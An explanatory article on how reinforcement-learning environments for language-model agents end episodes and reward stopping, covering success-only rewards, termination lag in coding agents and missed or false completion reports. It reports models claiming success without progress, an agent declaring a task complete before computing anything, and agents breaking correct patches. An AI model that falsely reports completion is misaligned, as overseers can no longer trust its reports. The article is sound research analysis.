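# How reinforcement learning environments for AI agents reward or penalise stopping

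## How does a training episode end for a language-model agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result with a number called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by using tools. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before writing the next command. The environment consists of this software and the rule that computes the reward.

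An episode, or run, is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt until the environment or the agent ends it. Much of the literature uses "rollout" or "trajectory" instead. A turn, or step, is one model output, usually a tool call, plus the environment's response.

Researchers have trained agents in this way to repair software, shop on simulated websites, complete everyday tasks across consumer apps and do household chores in text-based simulations. In each case the agent has to learn how to reach the goal and when to stop. What it can learn about stopping depends on who can end the episode and what the environment scores when it ends.

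### One coding task from prompt to reward

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters on bug reports from public Python repositories. In one task, from the chemistry library DeepChem, a user has shortened a dataset from ten rows to nine, but the function that reports the dataset's size still returns ten. The agent's prompt contains this bug report and general instructions. The agent works in a sandboxed copy of the repository, with ordinary shell commands, a few search and editing commands, and a command named `submit`.

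An illustrative run, in roughly the order of work that the instructions recommend, could look like this:

1. The agent finds the function that replaces part of a dataset and reads the code around it.
2. It writes a short script that repeats the user's example.
3. It runs the script and gets the wrong size.
4. It inserts one missing line into the repository (the project's real fix was one line long).
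5. It runs the script again and gets the right size.
6. It runs the project's existing tests.
7. It deletes the script.
8. It calls `submit`.

The `submit` command takes no arguments and ends the episode. The environment runs a hidden test only after that, which builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that the reported size is nine. The success-only reward is 1 if the repository passes and 0 if it fails, and turns 1 to 7 earn no separate reward. In the actual training, Golubev and colleagues added a penalty for runs of more than ten turns.

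In this run, the repository is correct from turn 4, the agent has evidence of that at turn 5, and the episode ends at turn 8. The agent gets no message at turn 4 that the hidden test would now pass, so some of the delay between turns 4 and 8 is sensible checking. But an agent could also spend thirty more turns before submitting, submit at once without checking, or never submit.

### Policy, return, advantage and critic

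The policy is the model regarded as a rule for acting: given everything in the run so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next output. Training changes the policy so as to increase the expected return, which is the total reward of an episode:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first turn, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each turn of delay. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. With that setting and a success-only reward, the return is the final 1 or 0, whether the run took eight turns or thirty-eight.

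The advantage measures how much better an action or a run did than some baseline. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The baseline can come from a critic, a learned model that predicts the eventual return, or the chance of success, from the current state of the run. Suppose a critic puts the chance of success at 0.60 just before the agent edits the file and at 0.75 just after. With γ at 1 and no reward for the edit itself, the estimated advantage of the edit is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a critic that makes one prediction before each turn and another before each token (a word or word fragment).

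Many agent trainers do without a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) runs the current policy several times on the same task and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. For run i in a group of n runs with rewards R₁ to Rₙ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Golubev and colleagues, who used a variant of GRPO, sampled ten runs per task. If four of the ten succeed, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Each successful run then has an advantage of about +1.22, and each failed run about −0.82.

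Every token the model wrote in a run receives that run's advantage. In the DeepChem example, the search in turn 1, the decisive edit in turn 4, the clean-up in turn 7 and the `submit` in turn 8 would all receive +1.22. The run's text also includes the environment's replies, but the trainer leaves them out of the update because the model did not write them.

Implementations differ on whether to divide by the standard deviation. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains an agent to locate the code relevant to a bug report, only subtracts the group mean. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, found that their agent did better without the division. Omitting it doesn't change the sign of an advantage, which still applies to the whole run.

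When all the runs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that this happened in 39% of the groups that a 7-billion-parameter model produced on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

### Ending a text and ending an episode

Much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models has concerned single answers, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem. In this setting, the model ends the episode by writing an end-of-text token, a special symbol that marks the response as complete. If it never writes one, the episode ends when the response reaches a maximum length. The length of an episode therefore depends on the model's policy, which Yang and colleagues describe as a design problem that classic reinforcement learning did not have.

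In an agent's run, a stop token ends only a turn. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe this process in AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps in which the agent acts by writing Python code. When the model writes its stop token, the environment executes the code and appends the result to the text, and the model continues. The episode ends only after a further event, so an agent can end every message correctly and still go on for dozens of turns.

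### What can close an agent's episode

Reinforcement learning usually distinguishes between two kinds of ending. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a widely used software interface for training environments, calls an ending a termination if it depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure, and a truncation if time ran out when the episode could have continued. No further reward is possible after a termination, so a critic should predict zero future reward there, but not necessarily after a truncation.

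**The environment detects success.** Some environments check the goal after every turn and end the episode once it is met. In an ALFWorld run that Chen, Yang and colleagues print, the task is to look at a book under a desk lamp. The agent goes to the desk, picks up the book and uses the lamp, and the run then ends without the agent declaring the task complete. An agent in such an environment cannot keep working after it succeeds.

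**The agent issues a done action.** This is `submit` in the coding task and `complete_task()` in AppWorld. Neither action is rewarded in itself, because the tests score the state the agent leaves behind. The done action can also be part of the task. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent must find and buy an item that fits a description, and the purchase ends the episode.

In other environments, the form of the agent's output counts as its declaration that it has finished. In the training loop of *One Tool Is Enough*, the agent continues as long as it writes tool calls, and its first output that is not a tool call becomes its final answer. The search agents in *CARL* (2025) likewise run until they give an answer or reach a step limit. This is the closest arrangement to single-answer training, because the agent stops by writing ordinary text.

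**A run can end when it reaches a limit** on turns, tokens or elapsed time. Most environments have at least one such limit, even if their runs usually end another way. Golubev and colleagues allowed 40 turns and about 65,000 tokens in the first stage of training, then 80 turns and about 131,000 tokens in the second. The designer chooses separately what reward a cut-off run receives.

The mix of endings can change during training. On a fixed set of 50 problems, Golubev and colleagues found that significantly more runs ended with `submit` in the second stage, and that the average number of turns also rose. They interpret this as a sign of longer and more complex reasoning. But the turn limit had just doubled, and some runs may have reached `submit` only because they had more turns, so the count alone cannot show that the agent got better at judging when to finish.

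**The trainer abandons the run.** Generating the runs is often the slowest part of training (about 95% of the time in the set-up of *Selective Rollout*), so trainers have a reason to stop runs that look uninformative or hopeless. *Selective Rollout* stops runs partway through, once the runs in a group have become so similar that they are unlikely to earn different rewards.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) instead predict how each run will turn out. Their predictor compares the actions and replies so far with finished runs on the same task, some successful and some failed. When the predicted chance of success rises above an upper threshold or falls below the matching lower one, the trainer ends the run and uses the predicted outcome as its reward. They tested this while training an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated retail customer service, with three repetitions of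 each configuration. One configuration with an upper threshold of 0.8 cut training computation by 47.3%, and the resulting agent solved 31.9% of test tasks, against 35.0% after ordinary GRPO. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 cut training computation by 63.0% but lowered the success rate to 28.3%. The drop from 35.0% to 31.9% is within the variation between repetitions, but three repetitions are too few to rule out a real loss.

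The trainer in this scheme also ends runs that look sure to succeed, so the agent receives no update on the steps it would have taken to finish, including any unnecessary work. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) goes further with coding agents. It stops runs before completion, scores each unfinished run against task-specific criteria, and trains on no complete runs. Its agent solved 51.6% of test tasks, against 49.7% for one trained on complete runs, and used 52.7% fewer tokens in training. These results don't show how well an agent learns to finish a task when its training runs stop before the end.

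*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that each method must specify how an incomplete run counts. It also warns that early stopping is less useful when the reward depends strongly on a late action, as it often does in agentic tasks. A done action is one such late action, because it normally comes last.

### Four environments compared

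The table shows how the four environments above end an episode and what they score. It omits penalties for invalid actions and for length. The entries for ALFWorld and WebShop follow the set-up of Chen, Yang and colleagues, those for AppWorld follow Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, and those for the coding environment follow Golubev and colleagues. Other trainers use the same environments with different limits and rewards.

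| Environment | What ends the episode | Turn limit in training | What the environment scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | The environment, on the action that completes the task | 50 | Whether the household goal holds: 10 if so, otherwise 0 |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | The agent, by making a purchase | 15 | The purchase: 10 if it matches the instruction fully, otherwise 0 |
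| AppWorld (consumer apps) | The agent, by calling `complete_task()` | 40 | The final state of the apps, including any changes nobody asked for, and the answer where the task needs one: the fraction of tests passed |
| Coding environment (GitHub bug reports) | The agent, by calling `submit` | 40, later 80 | The final state of the repository: 1 if it passes the tests, otherwise 0 |

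## Why does a success-only reward leave work after success unpenalised?

Suppose that two coding agents make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits its patch immediately, while the other spends 40 more steps rerunning tests, reading related code and reviewing its changes before submitting the same patch. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) uses this example to point out that a coding benchmark gives both agents identical credit. When the benchmark's tests also supply the training reward, both runs earn 1, so the 40 extra steps don't affect the reward.

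### Why stopping and continuing earn the same return

Call a state solved if it would pass the environment's tests were the episode to end there. An agent that stops in a solved state gets a return of 1. An agent that continues gets 0 for each further turn and then a final reward, which is 1 if the result is still intact and still counts. With no discount:

expected return from stopping = 1

expected return from continuing = 1 − (chance of losing the credit before the end)

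If continuing after success cannot lose the credit, a success-only reward favours neither stopping nor continuing. Extra turns neither add to the return nor reduce it, so both choices earn the same.

Several published training set-ups have this form. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. It defines the reward as 0 on every turn except the last, where it is 0 or 1, and sets γ to 1. Its training curves rise well above 1, so the software probably multiplies the reward by a constant, which leaves the two returns equal. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single reward at the end and no discount, for agents that search, call tools and automate tasks.

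*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a 0/1 reward for AppWorld and for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from Python repositories. The tests check the final state "independently of the form of the trajectory". The tool-use environment in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the agent's calls include a reference sequence and leave the program in the expected state. An agent can therefore make extra calls and keep the full reward, as long as they don't change the outcome.

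Other designs reward stopping and continuing differently. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) combines a reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure with 0.1 for each valid tool call, up to a total of 1, to encourage the agent to interact over many turns. If the trainer adds both parts at full weight, an agent that has solved a task in four valid calls gets 1.4 by stopping and 2.0 by making six more. The extra calls raise its expected reward if their risk of breaking the result is below 30%. In *StateAlign* (2026), by contrast, each further execution step multiplies the reward for success by 0.8, so delay lowers the return.

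The success-only objective has a precedent in planning theory. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) describes MAXPROB problems, in which the planner ignores action costs and maximises only the probability of reaching a goal. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of sequential decisions.) *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) expresses the same objective by assigning a cost of −1 to the step that reaches the terminal state and 0 to every other step. Minimising that cost is the same as maximising a success-only reward.

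In the 2012 definition, a system that enters a goal state stays there forever. Many agent environments lack this property. For example, a repository can pass its tests at turn 4 and fail them at turn 9. The strength of an agent's incentive to stop after success therefore depends on whether further work can undo that success and on what ends the episode.

### What ends the episode

**The environment closes the episode at first success.** ALFWorld worked this way in the run described earlier. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how TextWorld, a framework for text-adventure games, responds to each action with the new state, a reward and a flag that marks whether the episode is over. The agent never acts in a solved state, so its training runs contain no examples of it stopping or failing to stop there. If a developer later uses the model on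 tasks that it must end itself, its stopping behaviour has to come from other training or from habits it formed in unsolved states.

A success-only reward doesn't teach an agent to finish quickly either. In a textbook exercise set in the Technical University of Munich's *Exercises 06*, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. The robot shows no improvement because, without a discount, every run that reaches the exit returns 1, whether it took 20 moves or 2,000. Xu and colleagues list an action for ScienceWorld that waits for ten iterations, and waiting doesn't reduce the reward they use unless the run hits a limit.

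When the tests score the state at the end of the episode, the agent reaches solved states and can keep working. Hitting the turn limit does not reduce the reward for a run that has already succeeded. The expected return from continuing is 1 − b, where b is the probability that further work leaves the result broken at the end. If the agent breaks something and repairs it before the episode ends, it loses no reward.

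An environment can leave work after success unpenalised even if it has a done action. In Su and colleagues' set-up, an episode ends when the agent signals completion or reaches the turn limit, and the tests then check the state. On that description, an AppWorld agent whose task is only to change something in the apps would earn its reward whether it signalled completion or ran out of turns. If the task asks for an answer, the agent still has to deliver it through the done action.

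When the environment gives credit only after a done action, continuing adds the risk that the agent reaches the goal but never declares it done. The expected return becomes 1 − b − m, where m is the chance that the result survives and the agent fails to declare it in time.

An agent that knew the limit exactly could wait until the last permitted turn to submit and lose nothing. Ren and colleagues assume this knowledge in their mathematical treatment by including any remaining budget of turns or tokens in the history available to the agent. An agent without this information risks being cut off each time it continues.

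The pressure to submit soon after success depends on the turn limit. Suppose an agent solves a task at turn 10, then submits with a fixed probability on each later turn, and scores 0 if it is cut off before submitting. A limit of 40 turns gives it 30 chances to submit. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) used a limit of 16 turns for AppWorld, which would give it six.

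| Chance of submitting on each turn | Missed finishes with 30 turns left | Missed finishes with 6 turns left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 74% |
| 10% | 4% | 53% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 50% | almost none | 1.6% |

With 30 turns left, the reward creates a strong incentive to raise the agent's chance of submitting on each turn from 5% to 10%, but almost none to raise it beyond 20%. At 20%, the agent still takes five turns on average to submit. A tighter turn limit maintains the incentive to submit sooner for longer during training, but it also leaves less time to solve the task.

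### A 4% chance of breaking the result

When the tests score the final state, continuing after success lowers the expected return only because it might break the solution. Suppose further work has a 4% chance of leaving a solved task broken, which is within the 1–8% range that Cim and colleagues measured across models and benchmarks. The expected return is then 1 for stopping and 0.96 for continuing.

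GRPO has to detect this difference of 0.04 in small groups of runs. Szot and colleagues used groups of eight for AppWorld. If all eight runs in such a group reach a solved state, and four stop there while four continue, the chance that all four continuing runs keep their result is 0.96⁴, or about 85%. When they all do, every reward in the group is 1, so the policy learns nothing from it.

In most of the remaining groups, one of the eight runs continues after success and breaks its result. That run gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven get +0.38 each. Three of those seven also continue after success, and GRPO reinforces their extra turns along with the rest of the run. On balance the update favours stopping, because the one negative advantage outweighs the three positive ones combined.

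The difference in average reward between stopping and continuing after success is much harder to detect when the agent often fails to solve the task at all. If only half the runs reach a solved state, the expected difference between four runs that would stop and four that would continue shrinks to 0.02, while its standard deviation from chance alone is about 0.35. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,250 groups of eight, or 10,000 runs. When every run reaches a solved state, about 24 groups are enough.

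Large-scale training can include even 10,000 runs. Szot and colleagues collected 128 runs per update on AppWorld and 1,024 on their coding tasks. At those rates, 10,000 runs take roughly 78 updates on AppWorld and 10 on the coding tasks, where they evaluated the agents after 1,000 updates. The estimate assumes a fixed policy and equal risk on every task, neither of which holds in practice, but it suggests that a steady 4% loss could affect behaviour over long training.

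The agent can avoid that loss by stopping or by continuing more carefully. An agent that only reads files and reruns existing tests has almost no chance of breaking the result, so it earns nearly the same return as one that stops. Training could therefore make late edits rarer without shortening the runs.

### Checking a result against hidden tests

The calculation so far has assumed a state known to be solved. Cim and colleagues note that, in hindsight, further work on a patch that already passes the benchmark's tests cannot improve its score. But the agent cannot see those tests and has to rely on its own evidence. If it stops on a wrong result, it loses the whole reward, whereas an unnecessary check does not reduce the reward.

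Let p be the chance that the current state would pass. If there is a fault, a check finds it with probability d, and the agent then repairs it with probability r. Provided that the check can do no harm, it raises the expected return by

gain = (1 − p) × d × r

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for success and is 95% sure of its result. It can run a check that would find 30% of faults, and it has a 50% chance of repairing any fault it finds. The check raises the expected return by 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0075, from 0.95 to 0.9575. Since the reward doesn't penalise extra turns, the check is worth running.

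If the check finds nothing, the agent can be about 96.4% sure. A second check, equally good and independent of the first, would then raise its expected return by 0.0053. After ten clean checks the agent can be 99.85% sure, and an eleventh would add about 0.0002. The gain never reaches zero, so stopping and continuing are no longer tied, and an agent that maximised its expected return would keep verifying until it ran out of useful checks or turns.

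Real checks are rarely independent. Rerunning a test on unchanged code, for example, will usually find nothing new. If extra turns carry no penalty, the repeated test leaves the reward unchanged, so the agent isn't discouraged from running it.

A check can also do harm, by leading the agent to "repair" something that was correct. If a check raises a false alarm on correct work with probability f, and the resulting change breaks the work with probability h, the formula becomes

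gain = (1 − p) × d × r − p × f × h

If the false-alarm rate in the example is 0.2% and the change has a 50% chance of doing damage, the first six checks are still worth making but the seventh is not. The risk of breaking a correct result therefore gives the agent a reason to stop after the sixth check, even when turns carry no penalty. A penalty for each turn would make it stop sooner.

The incentive to verify disappears if the environment reveals the test results during the run. In the coding environment of Szot and colleagues, the agent writes a program, sees which tests failed and gets one more attempt. If no test failed, the agent knows that its program would earn the reward, so checking it again cannot help.

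### The cauldron argument

Soares (2017) made an early version of this argument using a hypothetical machine. His talk, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, uses a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full.

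Soares supposes that the broom runs a program with a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the expected score of each action it considers and picks one with a relatively high score. The score has a maximum, and it doesn't reward each bucket the way the bonus in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* rewards tool calls. Filling one cauldron therefore looks like a limited task.

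But suppose the broom is only 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might leak, or "full" might require water slightly above the brim. Another bucket would make success a little more likely, and the broom has resources to spare, so it fetches one. The coding agent is similarly uncertain about the hidden tests. In the formula above, as long as p is below 1 and the reward doesn't penalise effort, some further action may be worth taking.

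Soares also points out that the score omits other things Mickey cares about, such as keeping the workshop dry. Designers can add some of these to the reward, as AppWorld does with its test for unrequested changes. Such a test discourages careless extra work, but it also gives the agent one more condition to be unsure about and therefore to check.

The argument depends on a machine that calculates expected scores and acts on small differences between them. A trained language model may not work this way. For it to behave like the broom, training would have to reinforce behaviour that raises the expected score only very slightly, and the model would need some internal estimate of how likely its result is to pass.

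The sizes in the worked example make this doubtful for late checks. With the same comparison in groups of eight, detecting the gain of 0.0075 from the first check would take about 12,500 runs. Detecting the gain from the eleventh would take more than 400,000 runs that had already passed ten clean checks. If a trained agent makes an eleventh check, the reward for that check is therefore unlikely to be the cause. A general habit of checking is a more plausible explanation. The agent could have learned it on tasks where checks often found faults, or from text it imitated before reinforcement learning began. This explanation is conjecture, since the arithmetic gives only the size of the incentive.

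In the Nautilus interview *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator*, Soares warned that a system rewarded for desired behaviour could end up pursuing goals only loosely correlated with that behaviour. He compared this to human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who use birth control.

Su and colleagues describe an AppWorld agent that learned a finishing habit by imitation. They trained it to match the outputs of a version of itself that had seen hints about each task. With the hints, the model could solve one of the tasks in two turns. In a run without them, the trained agent copied the two-turn form and the closing call, but queried the wrong source, declared the task complete before computing anything and submitted a variable it had never assigned. A success-only reward would give that run 0, but the training used no reward.

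## How long do trained agents keep working after the goal is met?

A benchmark's final score doesn't record when an agent first succeeded, so to measure any work after that point, researchers have to check the intermediate states of a run as well as the last one. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, counted the steps an agent takes after it last completes a new part of its task, but set the count to zero for every run that completes the whole task. Their measure therefore captures agents that get stuck but excludes any work after success.

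### Testing every patch of a coding run

Cim and colleagues measured how much work coding agents do after the goal is met. They ran five models on repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks in nine programming languages) and the harder SWE-bench Pro, though not every model ran on every set. Most runs used OpenHands, an agent framework with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. One comparison used mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

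A program placed between the agent and the model saved the current patch (all changes to the repository so far) after each step. After each run, the researchers ran the benchmark's official tests on every distinct patch. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement could not influence what it did.

Let F be the first step whose patch passes the tests, and S the step at which the agent stops. Then

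termination lag = S − F

normalised termination lag = (S − F) / S

In the DeepChem run described earlier, the agent made the decisive edit at turn 4 and called `submit` at turn 8, a lag of 4 turns, or 50% of the run. If it had spent 30 more turns before submitting, the lag would have been 34 of 38 turns, or 89%.

The table gives medians over runs that ended with a correct patch, except for GPT-6 Luna's first-patch figure, which covers every run that reached a correct patch at any point. Each column's median is calculated separately, so the figures in a row don't combine exactly.

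| Model and benchmark | First correct patch (step) | Termination lag (steps) | Lag as share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Laguna-XS.2 spent similar shares of their runs working after success, but this amounted to about 10 steps for Haiku and more than 50 for Laguna. These shares also understate how much text the models processed after success, because a model rereads a growing history at each step. Between the first correct patch and the last step, the input grew by a median of 30% for Qwen3-Coder on Verified and 78% for Laguna-XS.2.

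The agents nearly always ended the solved runs themselves, with only 1–4% of these runs in each setting reaching a step or context limit. Some of Laguna-XS.2's longer lag may come from its higher limit of 250 steps, compared with 100 for Qwen3-Coder and the two commercial models. The choice of framework mattered less. Qwen3-Coder's median lag on Verified was 12 steps, or 37% of the run, with mini-SWE-agent, close to its 35% with OpenHands.

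After the first correct patch, agents spent 48–63% of their remaining steps on verification, which includes running existing tests, writing new test scripts and building the project. Exploration, such as reading files and reviewing changes, took another 15–29%. Further edits to the source code made up only 2–6%, except for Seed-OSS-36B on SWE-bench Pro, where they reached 19%. That model solved few tasks, so its figures come from a small sample.

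Those few edits caused most of the damage that shows up in the final score. Across the settings, 1–8% of runs that reached a correct patch ended with a broken one. Many others broke their patch and then repaired it. Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual broke 39% of its correct patches at some point and restored about four in five of them before the end. A reward based only on final success would not penalise those repaired runs.

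### Reaching a goal without reporting it

Nearly all the coding agents that kept working eventually submitted. In other environments, an agent can reach the goal and never declare that it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark built to count such cases. It places models in simulated houses and asks them, for example, to find an object, open a refrigerator or say whether a microwave is open.

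At each step the model receives one first-person image. It can move, look up or down, act on the object at a chosen point in the image, or issue a report, which is the done action and carries a status such as success, fail, open or closed. The model gets no message about whether an action worked. The benchmark contains 1,000 episodes with limits of 5 to 40 steps, and its main comparison covers 20 models.

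VIGIL measures world-state completion, the share of episodes in which the goal holds at the end, and benchmark success, which also requires a report that matches the actual state. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B are almost level on world-state completion, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but their benchmark success rates are 37.1% and 17.4%.

| Episodes out of 1,000 | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
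| Goal reached | 404 | 399 |
| Goal reached, correct report | 371 | 174 |
| Goal reached, no report | 17 | 201 |
| Goal reached, wrong report | 16 | 24 |

Missed finishes account for nearly all of the difference. In those episodes, InternVL3.5-38B mostly kept moving around the house after reaching the goal, and only a small fraction of its later actions were reports.

The contrast is greatest in the simplest task, where the agent has five steps to click on a visible object and report. InternVL3.5-38B clicked on the right object in 99 of 125 episodes but earned credit in only 20. Doubao-Seed-1.8 did so in 96 and earned credit in 94. The click doesn't change the scene, so the model's only evidence that the task is complete is its own action.

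When InternVL3.5-38B did report correctly, it did so an average of 1.4 steps after reaching the goal. This average ranged from 0.9 to 1.9 among the ten models that Chen, Fang and colleagues analysed in detail. An agent in VIGIL tends to either finish soon after reaching the goal or never finish, whereas the coding agents reliably finished, but late. This difference is partly due to the environments, because VIGIL's short limits leave little room for a long delay and its household tasks have no test suite to run.

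To test simpler explanations, the researchers also added two signals that showed the model when an object was out of reach or the model's path was blocked. InternVL3.5-38B's blocked moves fell from 11.94 to 7.38 per episode, but it ended episodes without a report about as often as before. For Doubao-Seed-1.8, the same signals raised the share of goals reached by 12.1 points and benchmark success by 12.6. In another test, the researchers removed two prompt instructions that warned against unsupported claims of success. InternVL3.5-38B ended 68.2% of all episodes without a report, compared with 66.1% under the original prompt, so the missing reports were probably not caused by those warnings making the model too cautious.

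Forcing every run to end with a report of success would help some models and hurt others. Applied to the saved final states, this rule raises InternVL3.5-38B's score from 17.4% to 29.1% but lowers Doubao-Seed-1.8's from 37.1% to 28.6%. The drop is partly because some tasks require an answer such as "open" or "off", so "success" is always wrong.

Other models made the opposite error, reporting success when they had not reached the goal. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did this in 650 of the 1,000 episodes, and in 88% of those it had made no measurable progress towards the goal. GPT-5.4 did it in 302 episodes and had made no measurable progress in 72% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 had only 15 missed finishes in the 252 episodes where it reached the goal, and GPT-5.4 had only 4 in 292.

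An agent that reports success on almost every task will rarely miss a finish, so a low count of missed finishes is weak evidence of good judgement. The difference between the two scores is weak evidence for the same reason. It is 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 for Doubao-Seed-1.8, although Doubao-Seed-1.8 succeeded far more often. A test of stopping behaviour therefore needs to count both missed and false finishes.

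### How much of the checking is waste?

For the coding agents, termination lag gives an upper limit on how many steps better stopping could save. A rule with access to the hidden tests, which no working agent has, could have ended each run at its first correct patch. This would have removed a median of 35–60% of the steps in solved runs in the core settings, kept every success, and rescued the runs in which the agent later broke its correct patch.

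Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2 would both have solved fewer tasks if they had always submitted after their first source edit. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder's first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch, but more than half of its runs never reached one. Always submitting after that edit would have solved about 36% of the 500 tasks instead of 43.8%. The same calculation for Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual gives about 25% instead of 48.0%.

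This comparison is crude, because for some agents the first edit was probably only the first of several planned edits. It still shows why it can be sensible to keep working after an edit, since the extra work turns some wrong patches into right ones. When the patch was already right, the extra work is counted as lag.

*CodeMidas* (2026), which trains coding agents in environments made from existing code, reports that runs in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks had a pass rate 4.2 percentage points higher than other runs by the same model on the same task (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). The comparison is observational, and an agent may be more likely to write a check in runs where it already understands the problem.

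A patch that passes such checks may still be wrong. In *EGSS* (2026), agents explicitly checked their own work in 440 of 500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, and 157 of those 440 runs (35.7%) ended with a wrong patch. An agent therefore has good reason to distrust an early "pass", but more checking of the same kind may achieve little, because it had already missed the faults in these patches. *EGSS* attributes the problem to checking from a single perspective and proposes comparing several candidate patches instead.

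*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the value of one more review. GPT-5.5 wrote a patch for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then reviewed each patch without running tests. The reviews fixed eight failing patches and broke two passing ones. Using the earlier formula for the gain from a check, the benefit was 8/500 = 0.016 and the harm was 2/500 = 0.004, for a net gain of 0.012 per task.

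An agent rewarded only for success should carry out that review. A user who pays for it gets one more solved task for about every 83 reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a review costs and how much harm a wrong patch does, so it can't be judged from the number of steps after success alone.

Cim and colleagues classify steps by tool and arguments and count all test runs as verification. Their shares therefore don't separate new tests from reruns on unchanged code, which are the clearest case of waste. They also use the benchmark's tests as their reference point, and these may miss real faults, so some late work could improve a patch without changing its score.

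Cruder ways of making agents stop earlier can lower their success rate. Lu and colleagues had a language model judge after every step whether the agent should quit because it had finished or was stuck. With Llama 3.1 70B on ALFWorld, this cut the average run from 19.0 to 13.4 steps, but the success rate fell from 76.1% to 70.2%. ALFWorld ends an episode when the goal is met, so early stopping can only shorten runs that have not yet succeeded, including some that would have gone on to succeed.

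### Lag before and after reinforcement learning

The measurements of coding agents and of VIGIL compare finished models whose developers used different data, prompts and training methods. Neither study varied the reward. A success-only reward could explain why the lag persisted, but so could imitation of careful programmers or instructions to run tests before submitting. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare training runs that differ only in their reward, and count missed finishes as well as lag.

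VIGIL includes one pair of closely related models. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-32B reached the goal in fewer episodes than the ordinary version (30.7% against 39.2%) but had higher benchmark success (26.4% against 18.9%). Stopping behaviour can therefore differ greatly within one model family. Chen, Fang and colleagues don't identify the cause.

*KARL* (2026) comes closest to measuring how long agents keep working after the goal is met, before and after reinforcement learning. It trains GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, to answer questions by searching a collection of documents, with rewards based on the outcome. It compares the original model with versions after one and two rounds of training, on 87 questions for which all three versions found every required document in both attempts. For each version, it counts the searches made after the last required document was found.

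All three versions made most of their searches after they had the documents they needed, but training greatly reduced the number of these later searches. On runs that ended with a wrong answer, the average fell from 134.0 to 95.6 and then to 56.5. A summary figure for all runs fell from 91 to 52 to 32, although it is unclear from the paper whether that figure includes the searches needed to find the documents. Accuracy rose from 53% to 64% to 71%, so on these questions the agent could make far fewer searches and still answer more accurately.

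An agent that has found the documents may still need more searches to make sense of them. Even so, the result is a counterexample to the idea that outcome rewards must leave long delays before the agent stops. The original model sometimes used all 200 permitted steps without answering. One possible reason for the result is that the agent earned credit only by answering, so continuing risked running out of steps first. This explanation is conjecture, because *KARL* has no comparison run with a different rule for ending.

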